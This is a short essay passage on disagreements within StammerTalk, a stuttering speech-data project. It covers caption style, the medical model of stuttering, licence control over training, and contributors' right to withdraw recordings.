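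People with the same disability disagree too. StammerTalk's organisers rejected the medical model and wanted captions that keep stutters. But 13 of 54 contributors said they enjoyed the session partly because they spoke more fluently than usual, and one was pleased that the project was advancing the treatment of stuttering in China. Whoever controls the licence can forbid companies to train speech-correcting software on the recordings. Contributors who disagree may have no more influence over StammerTalk's volunteers than over a company.

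Participants in a project need rules for handling disagreements, such as a vote on new uses and the right to withdraw a recording. Withdrawing a recording only affects future copies, because a team cannot easily remove one person's voice from a model it has already trained. Letting each user choose between verbatim and tidy captions avoids some disputes, but a designer still has to choose the default, and many people will never change it.
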